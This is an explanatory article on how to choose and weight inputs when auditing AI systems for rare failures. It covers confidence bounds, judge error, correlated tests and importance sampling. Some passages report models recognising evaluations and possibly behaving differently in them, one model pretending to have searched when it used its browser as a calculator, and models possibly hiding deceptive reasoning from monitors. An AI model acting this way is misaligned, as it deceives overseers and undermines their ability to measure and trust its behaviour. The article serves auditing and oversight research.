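# Choosing which inputs to audit when AI failures are rare and explanations cover single cases

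## What does an audit sample, and why does the choice of inputs matter?

To audit an AI system is to check whether it meets some standard, such as that a chatbot gives no instructions for making chlorine gas or that a coding assistant's code doesn't contain a certain security flaw. The auditor gives the system inputs (for a language model, texts called prompts or queries) and checks the outputs. No auditor can try everything that users will type. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. The auditor therefore has to select inputs, and what the auditor can conclude depends on how they were selected.

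In an audit, the *population* is all the inputs that a claim is about, each with its probability of occurring in use. Ordinary questions to a customer-service bot and deliberate attempts to break it are different populations, and the bot may do well on the first and badly on the second. A *failure* is an output or action that breaks the standard the audit applies. The *failure rate* is the probability that an input drawn from the population leads to a failure. Mild and disastrous failures count equally in this rate, so an auditor who cares about severity has to define severe failures and measure their rate separately.

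An audit also needs a *judge*, the person or model that decides which outputs count as failures. For large audits it is nearly always a model, and it makes mistakes. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026), one of the two authors scored 200 responses by hand without seeing the automated labels. The two sets of labels agreed on 80% of the responses, and the automated judge caught 76% of the failures the author had marked. When failures are rare, false alarms do more harm than missed failures. If the true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand, there will be about a thousand false alarms for each real failure.

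### Two ways for a failure to be rare

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so one prompt can bring a harmless answer nine times and a harmful one the tenth. *Query risk* is the probability that one fixed input leads to a failure when the auditor samples the output in this way. (Jones and colleagues call it elicitation probability, and Broadwater and Broadwater call it latent failure probability.) Write $P(x)$ for the probability that input $x$ occurs in use and $q(x)$ for its query risk. The failure rate $R$ is then the average of query risk over the population:

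$$R = \sum_x P(x)\,q(x)$$

Two systems can have the same $R$ even if their failures are distributed very differently across inputs. Suppose $R$ is one in a million. In one system, one in a million inputs in the population always causes a failure, and the rest never do. In another, every input has a query risk of one in a million. If an auditor tries a thousand prompts on the first system, running each one a thousand times reveals no more than running it once. On the second system, repeating a prompt is just as informative as trying a new one.

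Real models show both kinds of rarity. On the input side, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) traces the problem to training, which minimises average loss and so leaves models prone to very bad outputs on a small set of rare inputs. On the output side, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives an example with a single prompt. The researchers trained a model to write code that compares two secret tokens without its running time leaking anything about them. The model fails when it writes a plain equality test. Two thousand runs typically show no failures, so the researchers needed a few hundred thousand to measure the failure rates before and after training.

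Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them, or five of the 313. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The requests were written to be harmful, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use.

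Sampling each prompt more times may barely change the estimated failure rate but greatly change the list of prompts known to be dangerous. Broadwater and Broadwater gave 5,694 prompts to the model Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each in one run and 150 times each in a separate run. The share of unsafe responses was 7.50% in the first run and 7.54% in the second, but the number of prompts with at least one observed failure rose from 771 to 1,554. An input with query risk $q$ shows no failure in $N$ independent tries with probability $(1-q)^N$. At a query risk of 1%, five tries show no failure 95% of the time, and 150 tries show none 22% of the time.

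Query risk also doesn't carry over reliably from a prompt to its paraphrases. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without any attempt at trickery. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Phi-4's query risk at about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst rewording. An auditor who tests one phrasing has therefore tested only one input in the population, and it may be an unusually safe one.

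Failures also cluster. A *failure mode* is a group of inputs on which the system fails for a common reason or unusually often. Software testing had an earlier, similar concept, the failure region, which Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) define in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* as a set of failing inputs that one change to the program eliminates. They preferred this term to "the fault" because countless different changes would fix the same failures, so no single fault can be identified.

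If an auditor compares error rates across enough groups, failures will appear to bunch in at least one of them by luck. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, guard against this by shuffling the group labels to see how large a gap chance produces, then checking each surviving pattern on fresh examples. On samples from two public benchmarks, an existing search tool found groups with high error rates, but their procedure confirmed none of the patterns they had chosen to test.

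### The arithmetic of scale

The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of inputs. At a rate of one in a million, a service with a million queries a day would average one failure a day, and one with a billion would average a thousand. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) says OpenAI has since reported more than a billion active users.

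A system that averages one failure a day will still have some days without any. If it handles a million independent queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure that day is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^6}$, or about 63%. Angell and colleagues conflate the expected count with this probability in a footnote, using an approximation that works only when the expected count is well below one. At a billion queries a day, the distinction stops mattering because a day without failures is practically impossible.

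An auditor who draws 2,000 inputs at random from that same population, and looks at one output for each, has a 0.2% chance of seeing any failure. Jones and colleagues stress that audits can miss failures this way even when the test inputs come from exactly the same distribution as the inputs in use. A mismatch between the two makes things worse, but testing far fewer inputs than the system receives in use is enough to hide a failure. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, that fails in thousands of test attempts but works after perhaps a million in deployment.

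### Behaviour, mechanism and explanations of single cases

Everything so far concerns the *behavioural audit*, which examines the system's outputs on chosen inputs. A *mechanistic audit* examines the internal computation behind those outputs. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing tools on models with hidden behaviours, makes much the same distinction between tools. Black-box tools change how the auditor prompts the model or samples from it, while white-box tools read or modify the model's internal representations.

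The argument for examining a model's internals is that good outputs don't show why the model produced them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that behavioural tests cannot identify whether a model has the mechanism its developers wanted, and that a model may have learned to recognise tests and act differently in them. If so, the test inputs no longer represent the population, however carefully the auditor chose them. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026), by contrast, argues that mechanistic analysis can support strong claims about causes within a system, but that researchers find it hard to turn such findings into descriptions of behaviour that hold in other settings. Both objections seem fair. Examining internals also does not remove the sampling problem, because a mechanistic audit still starts from chosen inputs.

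Much of what auditors know about why a system produces its outputs comes from *local explanations*, which describe the system's behaviour at one input and sometimes state a region around it where the description should hold. A common type, feature attribution, gives each part of the input a weight for or against the output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate it with a model that predicts flu for one patient. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Their method, LIME, makes many copies of the input with some parts removed, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the closest copies counting most.

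They also applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. For one post, the explanation gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. This raised the suspicion of a problem, and a count over the training set then showed its extent, with "Posting" appearing in 22% of the examples and 99% of those in the atheism class.

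A second type of local explanation traces the model's computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completes with "Austin". They built a more readable stand-in for the model and used it to trace which internal features, roughly the concepts active inside the network, influenced which others. The trace ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas together with "capital" to Austin. When they then suppressed the Texas features in the real model and switched on California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

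Researchers call this kind of structure a *circuit*, meaning a small part of a network's components and connections that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the labelling of such circuits, and they report that earlier work found very similar steps in Llama 3.1 8B. The trace by Lindsey and colleagues is still local to one prompt, because their stand-in model uses attention patterns (how information moves between words) and error corrections taken from that prompt, and both differ for the next prompt. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes, which they describe as a biased sample.

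### Four ways of choosing inputs, and three goals

A random sample draws inputs with the probabilities they have in use, so the auditor can estimate how often the system fails. A weighted sample estimates the same rate by drawing extra inputs from wherever the auditor suspects failures, then correcting for the excess. It needs fewer judged outputs if the suspicion is right. In adversarial selection, or red-teaming, a person or another model searches for inputs that make the system fail. The auditor learns whether someone with that skill and budget can cause a failure, and how. Coverage-based selection sorts the possible inputs into kinds and tries some of each. It shows which kinds the system fails on and which kinds nobody has tried yet.

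How an auditor should choose inputs depends on the goal, and software engineers argued about the goals long before language models. Frankl and colleagues distinguish "debug testing", which looks for defects to remove, from "operational testing", which runs the program on the inputs it will meet in use and waits for failures. Debug testing may well find more bugs, but in their view it gives no technically defensible assessment of how reliable the program is afterwards. They count coverage-based methods as debug testing.

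Finding failures and estimating their rate can call for different inputs. Suppose a chatbot has two failure modes. One user in a thousand asks about drug doses, and the bot gets a tenth of those questions dangerously wrong, which adds one in 10,000 to the failure rate. The bot also fails every time a prompt ends in a certain odd string of characters, which happens once in a hundred million prompts. A red team might find the string in an afternoon, but fixing it would remove only about 0.01% of the failures. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about one dosing failure on average and almost certainly miss the string. If the string became public and attackers started typing it on purpose, the population of prompts would change, and so would these conclusions.

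An auditor who only wants to find a failure can use inputs from any source, and a biased source is often best. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a predictor on the results of their small run and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. Of the tenth ranked riskiest, 41% failed at least once in the large run, compared with 16% of all the ranked prompts. This method is good for finding failures, but the 41% is far from typical of the whole set.

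*Estimating a rate* requires a known link between the sample and the population, which many published figures lack. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on its o1 model, in which a monitor for deception flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. Multiplying that rate by a day's traffic would not give the expected number of flagged responses unless users' prompts resemble the synthetic ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues similarly argue that most pre-release evaluations have insufficient coverage, are unrepresentative, and are generally recognisable to models as tests. To address this, they take de-identified conversations from an earlier deployment and have the new model write the next response. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents this as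 a complement to red-teaming and targeted tests.

Outsiders have no such logs, though public conversations may serve as a rough substitute. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compared rates of undesirable behaviour on WildChat, a public collection of chats, with the rates in its own production traffic. The rates spanned four orders of magnitude across types of failure, and 95% of the predictions from WildChat fell within a factor of about eleven of the production rate. Such estimates can distinguish a one-in-a-thousand problem from a one-in-a-million one, but they are too coarse to show that a new model fails half as often as the old one.

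*Ruling failures out* is the hardest goal. By the formula above, the failure rate is zero only if query risk is zero for every input that can occur. A random sample without failures supports only an upper bound on the rate, which depends on the sample's size. Bertolino and Strigini state in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that only exhaustive testing can prove the absence of faults in software. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI regulation, arguing that a safety case based only on test metrics cannot support a claim that some property is absent. It proposes adding mechanistic evidence, but calls that proposal "a hypothesis to test, not a guarantee".

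## What does a random sample show when it contains no failures?

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 prompts at random from a chatbot's traffic, checks one answer to each and finds no failures. The failure rate may still be above zero, because a sample of that size can easily miss rare failures. But the auditor can calculate how high the rate could be before a sample with no failures would be unlikely.

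### The rule of three

If the failure rate is $R$ and the tests are independent, each test comes out clean with probability $1-R$, and all $n$ of them do with probability $(1-R)^n$. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5% and solve for the rate:

$$(1-R)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad R_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

$R_{\max}$ is the 95% upper confidence bound because any higher failure rate would produce a sample with no failures less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and $\ln(1-R)$ is close to $-R$ when $R$ is small, so the bound is roughly $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons use this "rule of three" when they read reports of zero complications in more than 30 patients.

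| Clean tests | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0000999% | 0.0001% |

At 95% confidence, 3,000 random tests with no failures put an upper bound of about one in a thousand on the failure rate. A bound of one in a million takes about three million such tests. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many audits. It isn't the probability that this system's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on how plausible different rates were before the tests.

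*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson interval, which generalizes this calculation to samples that contain failures. When a sample contains no failures, the lower end of the interval is zero, so the result is compatible with a system that never fails. A single failure among 3,000 tests raises the upper bound from 0.10% to 0.16%.

Random sampling does not require knowing where the failures lie. The share of failures in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, meaning that over many samples it averages out to the true value. This holds for any number of possible inputs, and whether the failures come from one odd string or from hundreds of unrelated weaknesses. If 10,000 random prompts produce seven failures, the estimate is 0.07%, with a 95% interval of about 0.03% to 0.14%.

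Small samples are still weak evidence about rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model's true failure rate is one in a thousand, 520 independent prompts would produce no failures 59% of the time. (AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.) Comparing two models takes many more prompts. An auditor needs about 3,700 per model for an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate, whereas 299 tests without a failure are enough to bound one model's rate at 1%.

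### The argument from software reliability

This arithmetic also applies to aircraft software. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss an often quoted requirement that civil airliners have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

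They ask what a long clean test would justify. Assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts with no opinion about it. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

Setting $t=t_0$ gives a probability of one half. A program that has run without failure for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must first run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testing a single copy would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at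 once would still take 114 years.

Fixing faults during testing doesn't overcome the method's limitations. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system that its developers repeatedly tested and repaired. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so clean tests from before the repair don't simply carry over to the repaired program. An auditor faces the same problem when a developer retrains a model after each round of testing.

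Butler and Finelli did find an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. At one input a day in use and a tenth of a second per test, their million years become about 16 months. Language models suit this kind of testing better than flight controls do, since auditors can run many copies in parallel. But their traffic is enormous. To show that a service with a billion messages a day will average at most one failure a day, an auditor must bound the failure rate at one in a billion, which takes three billion answers without a failure. In general, showing to this standard that $N$ uses will average at most one failure takes $3N$ failure-free tests.

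In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made much longer tests feasible, so trust in the test equipment and in the method of judging outputs now mattered more. They also denied having set a fixed limit, although other writers had often attributed to them a limit of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ failures per demand. The feasible limit depends on the system and the evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is difficult.

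All these calculations assume that the tests resemble actual use. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes use with an *operational profile*, which lists a system's operations and the probability of each. In an example from Musa (1999), a telephone system spends 18% of its operations on one kind of answered voice call, 17% on the unanswered kind, 15% on faxes and the rest on other operations. A thousand tests drawn from this profile would include about 150 faxes. A chatbot has no short list of operations, so a sample of past conversations usually has to serve as its profile.

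### Mistakes by the judge

False alarms and missed failures affect the bound differently. With a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and a judge that flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000, about 99% of the flags are false. Even a system that never failed would get through 3,000 tests without a flag only 5% of the time. Somebody therefore has to recheck the flags, which is easy for the three or so from 3,000 tests but laborious for the 3,000 from three million.

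Rechecking flags doesn't find failures that the judge missed. If the judge catches 80% of failures, each test has a probability of $0.8R$ of revealing one. The rule of three then bounds $0.8R$ at $3/n$, so the bound on $R$ rises from $3/n$ to $3.75/n$. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one in 800, and a bound of one in 1,000 requires 3,750.

The 80% is itself an estimate. If the judge caught eight of ten known failures, its true catch rate could be as low as 49% at the 95% confidence level. Using that figure loosens the bound to about $6/n$. Because either estimate could be wrong, the auditor can claim only 90% confidence in the result.

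Checks on judges are often too small to settle such questions. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, compared two model judges with human labels on 100 query-response pairs and found moderate to high agreement on most features. Even perfect agreement on 100 randomly chosen pairs would be consistent with a 3% error rate, thirty times the false-alarm rate in the example above. *Thomson* (2026) reports a safety test with 11,167 cases per model, but the researchers had not calibrated the test's automated labels against human judgement.

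The $3.75/n$ formula bounds the total failure rate, but a judge that catches 80% of failures overall may miss one failure mode completely. In that case, no number of clean tests can bound how often that mode occurs. Williams and colleagues see this risk with deception, because detecting it often depends on the model's written reasoning revealing its intent. Future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.

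They also had to allow for imperfect detection when they searched ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed their audit would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample, allowed for up to ten new kinds, and accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one, or 0.5% for each. A kind must occur about 20 times on average for the chance of fewer than ten occurrences to fall to 0.5%. With about 700,000 samples, that gives a detection threshold of 0.0029%. The rule of three, which requires only one occurrence and considers only one kind, would have given 0.0004%.

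The audit of GPT-5.4's traffic found no new kind of failure. However, the evidence for the assumption about detection is thin. The method would have caught one fairly common behaviour in an earlier model, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search.

### Tests that are not independent

Suppose an auditor takes 309 queries, has a model write 25 paraphrases of each, and all 7,725 prompts pass. If the tests were independent, this result would put an upper bound of 0.04% on the failure rate. But a system that handles one paraphrase safely will probably handle other paraphrases of the same query safely too, so each further paraphrase adds less information than an independent test would.

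The standard correction is the *design effect*. If each family contains $m$ prompts and the outcomes within a family have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ prompts estimate a rate about as precisely as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $m=25$ and $\rho=0.5$ the divisor is 13, and the 7,725 prompts are worth about 594.

Putting 594 into the rule of three gives a bound of 0.5%. Kaur advises against reporting a bound calculated this way, because the design effect is an approximation for variances and the exact bound requires a whole number of independent trials. One alternative Kaur recommends is a beta-binomial model, which gives each family its own failure rate and lets those rates vary enough to produce the correlation. In this example, each family of 25 then counts for about 3.8 independent prompts, and the bound is about 0.25%, half the 0.5% bound but more than six times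 the naive one.

A sample with no failures can't be used to estimate the correlation within families, because there are no failures to compare. Without an estimate from elsewhere, the cautious choice is to count each family as one observation. If the 309 queries are a random sample, their failure-free families put an upper bound of just under 1% on the failure rate, whatever the correlation.

In practice, the correlation can be small. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested refusals of biological research prompts, found that the identity of the prompt explained only 2.2% of the variation in outcomes. At that correlation, the 7,725 prompts would give as much information as about 5,060 independent ones. Angell and colleagues' rewordings of the xenophobia question also suggest that paraphrases can produce quite different results.

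Published test sets often contain families of related prompts. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, has 10,709 culture-specific prompts built from 1,452 underlying harms. It therefore averaged the results within about 1,400 groups before testing for significance, which changed the main effect only from 0.82 to 0.80. Grouping matters more for a zero-failure bound, which depends directly on the number of independent tests. The 11,167 cases in *Thomson* come from 3,867 families. If they were a random sample from use and none failed, the bound on the failure rate would be 0.03% counting cases and 0.08% counting families.

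Repeated answers to one prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew an answer judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't publish how many were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience.

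### Tests that differ from use

A sample with no failures bounds the failure rate only in the population it came from. Suppose a bot always fails on a kind of question that makes up 1% of real use but only one in 10,000 of the test prompts. A random sample of 3,000 test prompts has a 74% chance of including none of these questions. In that case, if the other answers are fine, the auditor will report that the bot fails at most 0.1% of the time, when it fails at least 1% of the time in real use.

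Safety benchmarks differ from ordinary traffic by design. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. When scored for similarity in meaning, benchmark prompts averaged 0.19 with each other and 0.055 with the real queries. Attackers' prompts may well be closer to the benchmarks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with the benchmarks.

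A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about where a transcript came from. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models. In each, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7.

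If a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, and recognised 90% of tests, only 300 of 3,000 clean results would be evidence of how it behaves in use. The upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, assuming the unrecognised tests were otherwise typical.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a pilot with 20 items, found that presenting a prompt as an evaluation raised one model's refusal rate by 11.8 percentage points. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that a model's saying it was being tested had limited effect on what it did. Even a small average effect could matter when failures are rare, because a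 failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses could disappear in tests without visibly changing the average.

The most direct remedy is to test on real traffic. Williams and colleagues use a method in which a new model continues conversations from an earlier deployment. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use, and it labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real traffic and 5.12% of simulated traffic. In this experiment, though, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations rather than another model's. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model persist when another takes over. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, conversations that began with different models differed in how test-like they looked.

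Replayed traffic can also miss failures for reasons other than recognition. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, but the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. A confidence bound accounts only for random variation in sampling, so it would not have revealed the problem. Their sample also excluded business customers, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so its estimates best represent the remaining traffic.

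The mismatch is larger with public data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used about 100,000 WildChat conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure whose true rate is 0.003%. But for the six categories most connected with agentic use, in which a model carries out longer tasks with tools, errors in predicting the production rate were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. WildChat contains few such tasks, and drawing more conversations from it wouldn't fix that.

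Even a sample of perfectly realistic traffic can be too small to include a rare failure. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it, and bounding the rate at one in ten million would take 30 million conversations without a failure. They suggest that future versions sample more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correct for the resulting bias.

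## How can auditors favour suspicious cases and still estimate a failure rate?

An auditor who has time to read only 2,000 of a million logged transcripts would spend nearly all of that time on harmless chats if they sampled at random. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends oversampling rare categories that matter, such as mental health crises that make up 5% of conversations. Suppose the auditor reads 100 crisis conversations and 100 others, and finds ten failures in the first group and one in the second. The raw failure rate is 5.5%, which is far too high for the whole pool because crises make up half the sample. Weighting each group by its real share of conversations gives an estimate of 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.45%.

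### Counting each failure by its chance of selection

The same correction works for single cases. Let the pool contain $N$ cases, let $\pi_i$ be the probability that case $i$ ends up in the sample $s$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the case is a failure and 0 if not. The *Horvitz-Thompson estimator*, which dates from 1952, divides each failure found by its probability of selection:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in s}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

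Auditors can select suspicious cases more often if they divide each selected case's result by its selection probability, so that a failure with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts as ten failures. Skalnes and Oberst (2026) note in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* that the resulting estimate is unbiased. Let $y_i$ be 1 if case $i$ is a failure and 0 if it is not, and let $\pi_i$ be its selection probability. The case contributes $y_i/\pi_i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and otherwise contributes nothing, so its average contribution is $y_i$. This works only if every case has a selection probability above zero. If the auditor could never select some of the failures, the estimate will be too low on average, no matter how many other cases the auditor reads.

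The estimate applies only to the pool. If the auditor read all million transcripts and found no failures, the pool's failure rate would be zero. By the rule of three, the rate in future use could still be as high as three in a million, even if the pool were a random sample of that use.

Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of the million transcripts as suspicious. The auditor randomly selects 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged transcripts to read.

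| Group | Transcripts | Read | Failures found | Each counts as | Estimated failures | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 200 | about 290 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 990 | 0 | about 2,970 |

The estimate is 200 failures in the pool, or 0.02%. The raw share in the sample is 1%, fifty times as high. But finding no failures in a sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts only bounds the failure rate in that group at 0.3%, which allows up to 2,970 failures among 990,000 transcripts. The unflagged group therefore limits how strong a safety claim the auditor can make. Reading all 10,000 flagged transcripts would give an exact count for the flagged group but would not lower the limit of 2,970. To lower it to 200, the auditor would have to read about 14,850 unflagged transcripts without finding a failure.

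A plain random sample of 2,000 transcripts could easily have given a better bound. If the pool holds 200 failures, such a sample has a 67% chance of containing none, which would give the auditor an upper bound of 1,500 failures in the whole pool. But the auditor would then have no failures to study and no idea where they occur. Reading flagged transcripts produced 20 examples and a fairly good count for the flagged group, although it left only half the budget for checking everything else.

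The usual standard error does not reflect the problem. The unflagged sample contains no failures, so its results do not vary and add nothing to the calculated uncertainty. The auditor would report a range of roughly 120 to 280 failures for the whole pool.

The estimate can also vary widely from sample to sample. If the unflagged group holds 990 failures, the auditor has a 37% chance of finding none and a similar chance of finding exactly one. Finding one would raise the estimate from 200 to 1,190. *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling* describes how very small selection probabilities make an estimate's variance large.

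### How far to tilt the sample

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a weighted sampling system that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to posts breaking a given policy. Auditing a chatbot's answers poses the same sampling problem. The system draws each post with a probability roughly proportional to its number of views times a risk score from a classifier. A small constant added to the score gives even apparently harmless posts a chance of being selected. In three policy areas, violations made up 6 to 11 times as large a share of the sample as when Pinterest sampled by views alone.

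In a simulation with 10,000 draws, sampling posts by risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the plain score. This tilts the sample so far towards high-risk posts that a few violations with modest scores carry very large weights.

Pinterest's dashboards track this with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the transcript example, the 2,000 readings have an effective sample size of about 1,020. That figure understates what the auditor learned about the flagged group, and Dobi and colleagues also monitor the number of violations found.

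A poor risk score makes the estimated failure rate less precise but adds little bias. When Dobi and colleagues made their simulated score worse at separating violations from harmless posts, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3%. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) similarly argues that sorting comments with a poor classifier before people read a random sample from each group makes the estimate less efficient but can't bias it.

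That guarantee assumes correct labels, and weighting makes some labelling errors very expensive. One false alarm among the 1,000 unflagged transcripts would add 990 imaginary failures to the estimate. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will produce about one such false alarm. When a Pinterest estimate moves suspiciously, the company labels the same sample again and sends the violations with the most influence to human experts. Dobi and colleagues also give a correction for the measured rate $m$. If the judge catches a share $r$ of violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless posts, the true rate is

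$$\frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

If $r$ is 90% and $f$ is 0.1%, a measured rate of 0.19% corresponds to a true rate of about 0.1%. The auditor has to estimate $r$ and $f$ on cases sampled with the same weights, because the judge may make more mistakes on risky cases than on a convenient test set.

Accountants do something similar when they sample individual dollars from a ledger and examine the invoices that contain them. A $10,000 invoice is a hundred times as likely to be picked as a $100 one, which suits an auditor who wants to know how much money the books misstate. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives the example of estimating job openings in a city, where a simple random sample would consist mostly of small firms with few openings. An AI auditor could likewise favour conversations in which a failure would do the most harm, but would have to divide each failure found by that conversation's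 selection probability to estimate the ordinary failure rate.

### How many cases to read in each group

The groups into which an auditor divides a pool before sampling are *strata* (singular *stratum*). An auditor can define them by anything known about every case beforehand, such as a classifier's score, the topic or an explanation of the model's answer. For a fixed number of readings, the estimate has the smallest variance when the number in each stratum is proportional to

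$$N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

where $N_h$ is the stratum's size and $p_h$ is its failure rate. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*. Larger strata get more readings because they count for more, and so do strata whose outcomes vary more. If every case in a stratum has the same outcome, one reading is enough to learn it.

The rule depends on the failure rates the auditor is trying to estimate. In the transcript example, if the flagged group's failure rate is 2% and the unflagged group contains about ten failures, the auditor should spend 69% of the readings on the unflagged group. If that group contains about 990 failures, the share rises to 96%. The even split in the example would be optimal only if the 990,000 unflagged transcripts contained about two failures, so an auditor who chooses it is already trusting the classifier to miss very few.

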